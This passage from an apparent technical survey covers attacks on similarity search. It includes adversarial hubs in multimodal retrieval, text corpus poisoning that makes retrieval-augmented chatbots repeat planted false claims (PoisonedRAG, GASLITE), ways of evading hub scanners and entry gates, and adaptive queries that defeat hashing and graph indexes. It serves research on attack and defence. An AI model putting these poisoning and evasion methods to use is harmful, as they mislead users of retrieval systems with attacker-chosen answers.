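| ImageNet-10 | 88.9% | 86.8% | 88.4% | 73.3% | 90.2% | 58.4% |
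| ImageNet-Dogs | 40.5% | 16.7% | 25.1% | 10.1% | 35.1% | 7.2% |
| STL-10 | 78.7% | 9.3% | 76.5% | 10.4% | 74.5% | 8.4% |

The patches barely affected a model trained on clean data. On ImageNet-10, for example, they lowered its accuracy from 89.5% to 89.0%. The poisoned models usually performed normally on clean images, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor. An exception was ImageNet-Dogs with 10% poisoning, where accuracy on clean images was 25.1%, compared with 36.6% for the unpoisoned model.

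The accuracies below 10% on STL-10 are surprising because, with ten clusters and ten equally common classes, the best pairing of clusters and classes always gets at least 10% of the images right. Zhou and colleagues presumably kept the pairing from the clean images, so some of the measured damage may come from whole classes moving together to another cluster. Much of the grouping survived, since the patched STL-10 images still had an NMI of 43.6% with 10% poisoning, compared with 68.5% for clean images.

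To give each class its own patch, the attacker must also know what the images show, although the model never sees labels. When the researchers poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy on patched images was 80.5%, compared with 73.3% when they poisoned all classes. The attack's strength also varied between models. At 10% poisoning on ImageNet-10, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 28.8% for VTCC, but only from 90.7% to 70.9% for PCLC.

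Zhou and colleagues partly repaired the poisoned CC model by training it to imitate a clean one on checked images, about 10% of the data. This raised accuracy on patched ImageNet-10 images from 73.3% to 85.8%. But the repair needs a clean model, and a defender who has one of similar quality could use that instead.

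## Planting hubs in embedding-based retrieval

To attack similarity search, an attacker only has to place one item closer to people's queries than the genuine items are, whereas spoiling a clustering requires changing how a whole data set divides into groups. Some items, called hubs, are unusually close to many queries even without an attack, and an attacker can build one on purpose.

### How embedding search works

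A neural network called an encoder turns each query into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and the search returns the k stored items with the most similar embeddings. The usual measures of similarity are cosine similarity and the dot product, which also grows with the lengths of the vectors. Some encoders handle both text and images, so the search can compare a caption directly with a photograph.

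Chatbots use this lookup in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system gives a language model the user's question, along with the k texts it finds as context for the answer (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024, *PoisonedRAG*).

The search compares every query with every item, so a new wiki page, forum post or product listing is a candidate result for every later query. A poisoned point in a k-NN classifier gets only one vote among k, whereas a retrieved item goes straight to the user or into the model's prompt.

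### Why hubs appear in high dimensions

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a data set appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, and in low dimensions most counts are close to it. In high dimensions, a few points have very high counts and many have counts near zero. For 10,000 normally distributed points and k = 5, the skewness of the counts, which measures how far they stretch towards high values, was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

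The hubs are the points nearest the centre of the data. In 100 dimensions, normally distributed points with a variance of 1 in each coordinate lie about 10 units from their mean, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The expected squared distance from a point to a random other point is its own squared distance from the mean plus 100, so a typical point is about 14.1 units from the others. A point two standard deviations closer to the mean is about 13.2 units from them. This difference of 0.9 units is about one standard deviation of the distances from any one point to the others, so the more central point enters many more lists of nearest neighbours.

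Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, this gap keeps growing with the number of dimensions once there are enough of them. Real data usually form clusters, and the hubs lie near the cluster centres. Across 50 real data sets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension.

Hubs form only when the data has a centre for them to be close to. They did not appear in experiments that used cosine distance on normally distributed data, whose directions spread evenly around the origin. Text embeddings, however, tend to concentrate in a narrow cone of directions, a property known as anisotropy, which gives an attacker a centre to target.

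### Building an artificial hub

The average of 25 unit query vectors, all at right angles to one another, has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each of them. If every genuine item has a similarity near zero to these queries, a planted item that points in the same direction as the average ranks first for all 25.

A relevant item would often have a similarity well above 0.2, but real queries are also not at right angles. If m queries have an average pairwise similarity of s, their average similarity to the direction of their mean is

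√(s + (1 − s)/m).

With s = 0 and m = 25, this gives 0.2 again. With s = 0.219, it never falls below 0.468, however many queries there are.

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) measured that value of s for random captions in ImageBind, an encoder for text, images, audio and other inputs. The captions' measured similarity to their centre was 0.454, close to the formula's prediction. An image and its own caption had an average similarity of only 0.311, because ImageBind keeps images and text in largely separate regions. An image at the centre of the captions would therefore be closer to a typical caption than the correct image is.

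To make such an image, the attacker starts with any picture g, such as an advertisement, and averages the embeddings of some sample queries, each scaled to length 1, to get a centre c. The attacker then looks for a change δ that maximises

cos(f(g + δ), c),

while keeping the change to each pixel value below a fixed limit. Here f is the image encoder, and the attacker can follow its gradient, as in the attacks on Deep k-NN. The other items in the collection do not appear in the objective, so the attacker does not need to know them.

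The sample for a universal hub contains queries on many different subjects. To make a concept-specific hub, the attacker uses only queries about one subject, so that the system retrieves the item for those queries and not for others.

### One image for 21,000 captions

Zhang and colleagues tested universal hubs on MS COCO, using 5,000 photographs as the collection and 25,000 captions as queries. They built each hub from 100 random captions and changed each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. The table gives averages over 100 hubs for four encoders. In the last column, the attacker could not use the target encoder and built the hub using the other three.

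| Encoder | Correct image first, no attack | Correct image first, with hub | Hub first | Hub in top ten | Hub first, encoder unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% | 76.9% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% | 76.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

With ImageBind, an adversarial hub was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. Because the hub takes only one place in each list, the share of captions with the correct image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

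The attack worked on an unseen encoder only when the attacker had a closely related one. ImageBind builds on the visual encoder of OpenCLIP's ViT version, so a hub made for one usually works on the other. An attacker without a related encoder can instead query the target system repeatedly. With 100,000 queries per hub, this method ranked the hub first for at most 5.0% of captions and in the top ten for 15% to 23%.

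A hub's success also depends on the sample queries used to build it. Hubs built from video captions still ranked first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, but those built from bird descriptions ranked first for only 4.8%.

Image-to-image search was more resistant. On a collection of 200 bird photographs, an ImageBind hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, although it reached the top ten for 87.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images are already close to other images, so a hub must be even closer to the query to rank first. They also attacked an image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company, without access to its exact encoder. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%.

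### Why corrections for natural hubs miss concept-specific ones

Methods for suppressing natural hubs predate attacks that plant artificial ones. Query-bank normalisation records which items a bank of typical queries retrieves. When one of those items ranks first for a new query, the method divides its score by a sum that grows with the item's similarity to the bank's queries, so an item similar to many of them drops in the ranking.

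This method worked well against universal hubs. On MS COCO with ImageBind, it cut the share of captions for which the hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero, and the share for which it ranked in the top ten from 99.0% to 12.2%. However, the method has to redo its calculations whenever someone adds an item. A faster variant still let the hub into the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

Zhang and colleagues built two kinds of concept-specific hub. One targeted all captions containing a given word, and the other targeted one of 1,000 clusters of similar captions.

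| Hub | First for target captions | First for other captions | First for target captions, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 28.6% | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| One cluster | 100.0% | 8.6% | 95.3% |

Normalisation barely affected these hubs because most queries in the bank were about other subjects. A hub for captions about skiing has little similarity to queries about kitchens, so its divisor stays small. The cluster hubs probably outperformed the word hubs by so much because captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, which leaves their centre far from many of them.

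The attack did not take the defence into account. Image compression, blurring and similar filters worked no better. They reduced ordinary retrieval accuracy by an average of 14.1%, and hubs designed for these filters were still the top result for 24.6% of captions.

### Poisoning with text

An attacker can adjust an image in tiny steps but can change text only by whole words or word pieces. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to choose replacements that raised a passage's average similarity to a set of training queries. To make several passages, they grouped the queries with k-means and wrote one passage for each group.

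The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for new questions from Natural Questions, a collection with about 2.6 million passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, the attack reached at least half of the questions on each of these retrievers. Passages made for Contriever also worked on subjects the attacker had not prepared for, reaching 94.1% of questions about finance. Their success rates on other retrievers were below 0.5%, even on the fine-tuned version of Contriever. A keyword search engine never returned them in the top 20. Most of the passages were gibberish, which makes them easy to filter and of little use for spreading a message. When the attacker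 fixed the opening words to carry a false claim, success on Contriever fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, argue that neither extreme of earlier work was realistic. Few attackers care about every possible question, and few know the exact words a user will type. Their attack, GASLITE, appends optimised text to a message of the attacker's choice and aims for the centre of a sample of queries, much like the image hubs. They tested it on nine retrievers with three kinds of target:

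- For a single known query, the planted passage consistently came first.
- For queries about one concept, such as a public figure, planted passages reached the top results for most unseen queries while making up no more than 0.0001% of the collection. In a collection of nine million passages, that is nine.
- For queries on all subjects, the attack still worked but needed many more passages.

Finding the best set of passages for many queries is NP-hard, as is placing poisoned points inside as many targets' balls as possible, so GASLITE also uses k-means to divide the queries.

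Retrievers varied greatly in their vulnerability to the attack. Contriever was unusually vulnerable, so the many earlier studies that relied on it may have made retrieval look more fragile than it generally is. Retrievers that use the dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, possibly because lengthening a vector raises its score for every query it points towards. More anisotropic retrievers were also more vulnerable, as the formula for average similarity suggests. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tested common defences, versions of GASLITE designed to evade them succeeded.

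*PoisonedRAG* has a narrower aim, which is to make a chatbot give a chosen answer to a chosen question, such as "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. The search has to return the planted text for that question, and the language model has to give the chosen answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues write a separate part of the text to meet each condition. Five texts per question, added to a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones, produced the chosen answer 97% of the time, although the attacker had no access to the retriever, the database or the language model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

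Each of these texts needs to be close to only one question, so it is not a hub. A defence that looks for items with too many neighbours is therefore unlikely to detect it.

### Scanning a collection for hubs

In February 2026, researchers at Cisco and Tel Aviv University released an open-source scanner for adversarial hubs, described in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026). It runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results, giving more weight to high positions. It compares each count with the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort an average. It also checks whether the queries that retrieve an item cover many unrelated subjects, and whether the item keeps appearing after small random changes to the queries.

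The researchers planted ten universal hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. The ten most suspicious items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. In a collection of financial texts, the five most suspicious items were the five planted hubs.

Concept-specific hubs were harder to find. When a collection contained ten of them and 15 harmless universal hubs, the ten-item review list contained only universal hubs. Repeating the scan with queries from the targeted subject found all ten concept-specific hubs. A defender would not usually know which subject the attacker had chosen, so they would have to scan each subject separately.

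To estimate the number of false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million web passages with no planted hubs. Only 0.1% scored above 5.0, while planted hubs in earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17. This gap is encouraging, but the earlier collections were much smaller. The method also assumes that hubs are rare. On a collection of computer code, its score for ranking hubs above normal items was perfect when hubs made up at most 2% of the items, but fell to 0.76 at 10% (0.5 is chance).

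The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the scanner. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker might evade it and leave testing this to future work.

### Screening new items

A scanner finds a hub only after the hub has entered the collection, so users may see it before the next scan. In *When Global Gating Is Enough* (June 2026), Pathak and Sharma proposed checking each document before the search can return it. Their gate stores 5,571 reference queries, called sentinels, and records how similar a document must be to enter each one's top ten. It then counts how many of these lists a new document would enter and holds the document for review if the count exceeds a limit of about four.

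On 100,000 financial and biomedical documents, the gate caught every universal hub and held back about 1% of ordinary documents. On average, it caught 91% of hubs written as actual text instead of ideal vectors. Storing a document took about 3% longer with the gate.

It also flagged 86% of the natural hubs, the 1,000 genuine documents retrieved most often for real queries. The count alone does not distinguish popular documents from planted ones, so someone has to check where the flagged documents came from.

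The gate also worked well against concept-specific hubs. Pathak and Sharma simulated an attacker who penalises a hub for appearing outside its target subject. A larger penalty makes the hub less conspicuous but also less useful to the attacker.

| Penalty | Share of all sentinels reached | Share of target subject reached | Hubs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 59% | 100% |
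| 4 | 1.1% | 25% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 7% | 35.5% |

At a penalty of 2, the hub still entered the lists of about 370 sentinels, far above the limit. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to anisotropy. All subjects lie within the same narrow cone, so a document that moves towards the centre of one also moves towards many others. A separate limit for each subject brought no reliable benefit. The gate was less effective in two cases. With one strongly anisotropic encoder, it caught only 58% of concept-specific hubs, and a hub in a small, isolated subject such as COVID-19 research could evade it.

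### Ten quiet documents around one query

Two months later, Pathak and Sharma (2026) attacked their own gate in *Coverage Is Not Containment*. Their attacker wants to control the results for one query and can add several documents. Each document lies close to the target query and appears in too few sentinels' lists to trigger the gate. Ten such documents took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places.

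In a test on a complete RAG system, with attack documents written in ordinary prose, the language model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target queries. It never did so without the attack. A filter for unnatural text flagged none of the documents. Other defences have the language model answer from each retrieved text separately and combine the answers, so that a few bad texts cannot decide the outcome. These defences need most of the retrieved texts to be genuine, but none were genuine in this test.

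The two papers assume different attackers, so their results are compatible. The June paper's gate relies on a harmful document having to come up for many queries, and the paper explicitly excludes attacks on a single query and attacks with several coordinated documents. The August attacker needs to target only one query and knows the encoder, the sentinels and the limit, and the system does not check who submitted the documents. Even a single document placed exactly at the target query passed the gate for 50.6% of queries.

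Pathak and Sharma next checked documents in batches, measuring how similar the documents in a batch were to one another and counting the sentinels they shared. Together, the two checks caught tightly packed attack documents. An attacker who knew about the checks could spread the documents out and still take an average of 4.5 of the ten places undetected, or 7.8 on a collection of general web text.

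The August paper also argues that no better check on entry would solve the problem. It considers any screen that sees only the embeddings of the new documents and the sentinels. Recall is the share of attack batches that the screen flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate batches that it flags. For every such screen,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of attack batches and legitimate batches, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The inequality follows because "the screen flags this batch" is an event. If the distance is 0.05, a screen with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 6% of attacks.

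The inequality does not determine how large the distance is, so the argument depends on measurements. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on every signal they could compute from the embeddings and sentinels. It perfectly separated attack batches from genuine batches of documents, including those on niche subjects. Its performance fell to chance only when the researchers had moved the genuine batches' embeddings to places where the gate would admit them. At a false-positive rate of 1% on a mixture that included these moved batches, it caught 4.2% of attacks.

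The moved batches represent legitimate uploads on subjects that the sentinels cover poorly. If such uploads are common, screening embeddings on entry cannot stop this attack without also blocking those uploads. A trained classifier might work quite well if they are rare, but Pathak and Sharma did not measure how often real uploads look like this. This limit does not apply to screens that check a document's source or wording.

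Their own solution works only once people use the search. A new set of documents on a real subject should come up for many different queries, while the attack documents come up for almost none except the target. A detector that looks for recent documents retrieved by such a narrow range of queries caught all 300 attacks in a test, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Of the defences from 2026, the batch checks were tested most directly against an informed attacker, and they failed. The June gate was tested against an attacker who tried to make hubs less conspicuous, but not against one who used several documents. The demand detector has not been tested against an informed attacker. Pathak and Sharma expect that such an attacker could weaken it by targeting popular queries, by waiting until the planted documents no longer count as recent, or by sending fake queries to create the missing demand.

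## Queries that make approximate nearest-neighbour search fail

A planted hub works by being closer to the query than the genuine items are. An attacker can also leave the collection unchanged and choose a query whose nearest neighbour an approximate search misses. An exact search cannot miss it because it compares the query with every item, but this takes longer as the collection grows. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured 70.5 milliseconds per query for an exact search of 500,000 documents and 0.7 milliseconds for an approximate one.

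Large systems usually search only a small part of the collection, so they sometimes miss the nearest item. A classifier built on such a search can give a wrong label even when the query has not crossed a cell boundary. The certificates for k-NN in earlier sections do not cover this case, because they assume that the classifier finds the true nearest neighbours.

### Hashing with sampled bits

Locality-sensitive hashing, which Deep k-NN also used to look up neighbours, sorts items into buckets so that close items are likely to share one. For strings of bits, where distance is the number of bits that differ, the system draws a random set of bit positions for each of several tables and files every item under its values at those positions. It compares a query with a stored item only if they agree on all the sampled bits in at least one table.

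Suppose each item has 1,000 bits and the search uses 20 tables, each of which samples 30 bits. If a query differs from a stored item in 50 bits, each sampled bit agrees with probability 0.95, and all 30 bits in a table agree with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 0.215. The search misses the item only if it matches the query in none of the 20 tables, which happens with probability (1 − 0.215)²⁰, or about 0.8%. An unrelated item differs from the query in about half its bits and has about a one in a billion chance of matching in a given table, so the search skips almost all such items.

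The 0.8% figure applies to a query fixed before the system drew the bit positions. An attacker who has learned the positions can copy the stored item and flip one sampled bit per table. The copy differs from the stored item in at most 20 bits, but these include a sampled bit from every table, so a search using the copy always misses the stored item.

For any fixed query, most draws of the tables work, but every draw of 20 tables leaves some queries that fail. The standard guarantee covers only fixed queries, not queries that someone chooses after seeing earlier answers, because those answers depend on the tables and can reveal which bits they sample.

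### Finding a missed query from answers alone

Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, showed how to find a query that makes the search fail without seeing the hash tables. Their attacker knows the stored items and the settings, but otherwise sees only the answers to its queries. The system should find an item within distance r of the query and never returns one beyond cr, where c is greater than 1. If an item lies between the two distances, the system may return it or nothing.

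The attacker picks a stored item z that is far from all the others, so that every query near z returns either z or nothing. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start with a query at or near z that returns z.
2. Move away from z by flipping randomly chosen bits, until z no longer comes back.
3. The last flip broke every table that still matched, so all of those tables sample that bit. Return to the query from step 1 and flip only this bit.
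4. Repeat from step 2 until the query itself returns nothing.

Each round flips one bit and breaks at least one table, so in the example an attacker who starts from z needs at most 20 rounds. The attacker can speed up step 2 by flipping 200 random bits at once, which breaks all 20 tables with a probability of about 98%. Repeatedly halving the range then finds the decisive bit in eight queries. The whole attack takes about 200 queries. An attacker who instead tried random queries that differ from z in 20 bits would need about seven million attempts on average.

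At a distance of 50 bits, however, random guessing succeeds about once in 125 attempts, so the attack has no advantage. Kapralov and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that random guessing was more efficient with very few tables, but that the attack became exponentially faster by comparison as the number of tables grew.

They also proved that the attack succeeds with a probability of at least 1/4 − 1/n for n stored items. It needs on the order of λ log(cr) queries, where λ is a setting that multiplies the number of tables. The theorem has several conditions, with d as the number of bits:

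- Every other item is at least 2cr from z.
- r lies between 28 ln³ n and d/(28 ln n).
- c lies between 1 + (80 + 16 ln(λ + 1))/ln n and ln n.
- 8e²(λ + 1) is at most n^(1/8) and at most r/ln n.

Taken literally, these conditions require more than 100 trillion items with hundreds of millions of bits each. The theorem therefore describes how the attack scales, and only experiments can show whether it works on ordinary data.

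The experiments used up to 10,000 items from each of several data sets, including black-and-white MNIST digits, records of visits to Microsoft's website and descriptions of mushrooms. On most data sets, the attack reliably found queries that made the search fail only at distances much larger than r, where the search is not guaranteed to find the item. One reason is that real items were less isolated than the theorem requires. On artificial data, a modest increase in λ also stopped the attack at distance r.

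### Three routes to robust search

*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) considers a stronger attacker, who also chooses the stored items and has unlimited computing power. The attacker knows the algorithm but not its random choices, and chooses each of up to Q queries after seeing the earlier answers. The system fails if any answer is wrong.

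**Fair sampling** returns a random item from all those within distance r of the query, each with the same chance, or nothing if there are none. The probabilities depend only on the query and the stored items, which the attacker already knows, so the attacker learns nothing about the hash tables from correct answers. The attack on ordinary hashing relies on queries at a distance between r and cr from a stored item, where the answer depends on the tables, but a fair search never returns an item beyond r.

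The search can be slow because it may have to check many items at distances between r and cr from the query. Its running time grows with D, which is roughly the number of items within cr of the query divided by the number within r. An attacker who chooses the data can make D very large by placing one item within r of a query and most of the others just beyond r.

A computation is **differentially private** if changing one entry in its input barely changes the probability of any output. Here the system keeps on the order of √Q independent copies of the tables, and each entry is the random choices behind one copy. For each query, the system searches a few copies, chosen at random, for an item near the query. It adds random noise to the fraction of searches that find one, then checks whether the result exceeds one half. No single copy affects the answer enough for the attacker to learn its tables.

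Noise can protect a yes-or-no answer but not a returned item, because that item must be one of the stored ones. Andoni and colleagues therefore divide the data into groups, run the private test on each group, and check every item in the groups where the test returns yes. The running time no longer depends on D, but it is always at least about √n.

A faster version combines privacy with fair sampling. It divides the range from r to cr into k rings. The number of items can grow by a factor of at most n across the whole range, so in at least one ring it grows by a factor of at most n^(1/k). Fair sampling is fast in such a ring, and the system uses the private test to choose one.

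With enough tables, the search almost certainly works for every query, so even an attacker who reads all the tables has no missed query to find. There are 2^d possible queries of d bits. If each has a probability below 1/(100 · 2^d) of failing, the probability that any of them fails is below 1%. In the example, each extra table multiplies the probability of a miss by 0.785, so about 2,900 tables are enough, compared with the original 20. Each search can check a random sample of the tables instead of all of them, because a close item matches in many tables.

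The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent ρ falls as c grows, and for bit strings the best known value is 1/(2c − 1). The last column gives the part of the query time that depends on n, for a billion items and c = 2. In that case, ρ is 1/3 and the ring method's exponent β is 0.55.

| Structure | Query time | Space | A billion items, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hashing | d · n^ρ | n^(1+ρ) | 1,000 |
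| Fair sampling | d · (n^ρ + D) | n^(1+ρ) | 1,000 + D |
| Private tests on groups | d · n^(1/(2−ρ)) | √Q · n^(2/(2−ρ)) | 250,000 |
| Private choice of ring | d · n^β | √Q · n^(1+β) | 84,000 |
| Correct for every query | d · n^ρ | d · n^(1+ρ) | 1,000 |

A structure that works for every query is as fast as ordinary hashing but takes about d times as much space, where d is the number of bits per item. The private methods' factor of √Q, where Q is the number of queries, reaches the same size for 1,000-bit items after a million queries, which a busy search service could receive quickly. These methods also have large hidden constants. For a million queries, the proof for the yes-or-no test requires tens of millions of copies, although proofs of this kind rarely try to keep constants small. Andoni and colleagues leave implementing their methods to future work.

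Kapralov and colleagues tested two simpler defences with limited memory. One kept several copies of the tables, queried a random sample of them and returned any item it found. It resisted the attack better than ordinary hashing with the same number of tables, and often better than ordinary hashing with more tables. The other added noise, as in the private test. It revealed less about the tables but more often returned nothing when it should have found an item.

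They recommend hashing methods that never miss a close item for sensitive uses. But the running time of these methods is random, and the guarantee on it again applies only to queries fixed in advance, so an attacker might look for queries that make them very slow.

### Furthest neighbours

Some outlier detectors and complete-linkage clustering need the item furthest from a query. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) gives the first data structure for this problem that withstands adaptive queries and can take less time than checking every item. It returns an item at least 1/c times as far away as the furthest one, in time of order d · n^(1/c²), which matches the dependence on n of Piotr Indyk's 2003 method. It uses space of order d · n^(2/c²) + d² · n^(1/c²).

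With high probability, the structure is correct for every possible query, so it stays safe even if the attacker sees its random choices. Unlike the private methods, it has no limit on the number of queries.

The paper also presents an attack on Indyk's method, which projects the items onto random directions and checks the items with the largest projected distances. The attacker places a query slightly away from one group of items, along one of these directions. This makes the group's projected distance so large that its members fill the list of candidates, and the search never checks a second group much further away. The attacker has to know the direction, whereas Kapralov and colleagues' attacker needed only the answers.

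### Graph indexes

Most large systems search a graph instead of hash tables. *Toward Efficient and Scalable Design of In-Memory Graph-Based Vector Search* (2025) calls graphs the method of choice for applications that can accept weaker theoretical guarantees in return for speed. The best-known type is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which Azure AI Search, Amazon OpenSearch Service and Elasticsearch use.

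HNSW links each item to some of the items near it. A search starts in a sparse upper layer, repeatedly moves to the linked item closest to the query, and works down to a bottom layer that contains every item. There it keeps a list of the closest items found so far and follows their links until it stops finding closer ones. The search cannot return an item it never reaches, which also makes planted documents harder to retrieve.

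Some queries fail even without an attacker. Recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours that a search returns. In *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025), average recall on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, was 0.97, but recall was below 0.9 for about 1,000 queries. *Towards Robustness* (2025) examined queries with very low recall and found that the search had settled in the wrong region. On a collection of ten million items, when recall was 0.3 or less, over 41% of the returned items were not even among the true 100 nearest. An attacker with a copy of the index could look for such queries by comparing the index's answers with those of an exact search.

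*Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (Indyk and Xu, 2023) presents two-dimensional data sets on which graph searches fail badly. In one, a dense group containing 10% of the points lies fairly close to the query but has no links to the nearest neighbour. Another group has such links but lies further from the query, so the search explores the whole first group before trying the second. Indyk and Xu tested ten graph methods with a candidate list sized at 10% of the data. Average recall of the five nearest neighbours was 0.1 for HNSW and at most 0.42 for any method. They left open whether an attacker could find equally bad queries for real data.

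One graph index, Microsoft's DiskANN, does have a guarantee for every query when it is built with its slow construction method, which considers every pair of points. With the usual setting, the search returns an item at most about three times as far away as the nearest one. The proof uses only the triangle inequality and involves no random choices, so seeing earlier answers doesn't help an attacker. But the bound on the time per step grows as 8 to the power of the data's intrinsic dimension, which is about a billion for ten dimensions. Construction also took several hundred hours for more than 100,000 points.

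*On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* (Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues, 2026) proves that every standard graph method, including HNSW, must sometimes examine a number of items proportional to n. Its example places items at different distances from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two items is then the sum of their squared distances from the origin. If the query is the item at distance 10, its squared distances to the items at 1, 2 and 3 are 101, 104 and 109. If the query is the item at distance 20, they are 401, 404 and 409. The order is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which way the search should go. Allowing approximate answers does not help, because the correct item is at distance zero.

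This example needs as many dimensions as items, far more than real embeddings have. Daliri and colleagues also showed that a graph search can have guarantees similar to those of hashing if the graph includes extra points that guide the search but are never returned. Their construction imitates hashing with random directions, and its guarantee also applies to a query fixed in advance.

*Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) uses a sample of queries to bound the probability that a new query from the same workload falls below a chosen recall on HNSW and other graph indexes. The bound does not apply to an attacker's queries, which may not resemble that workload.
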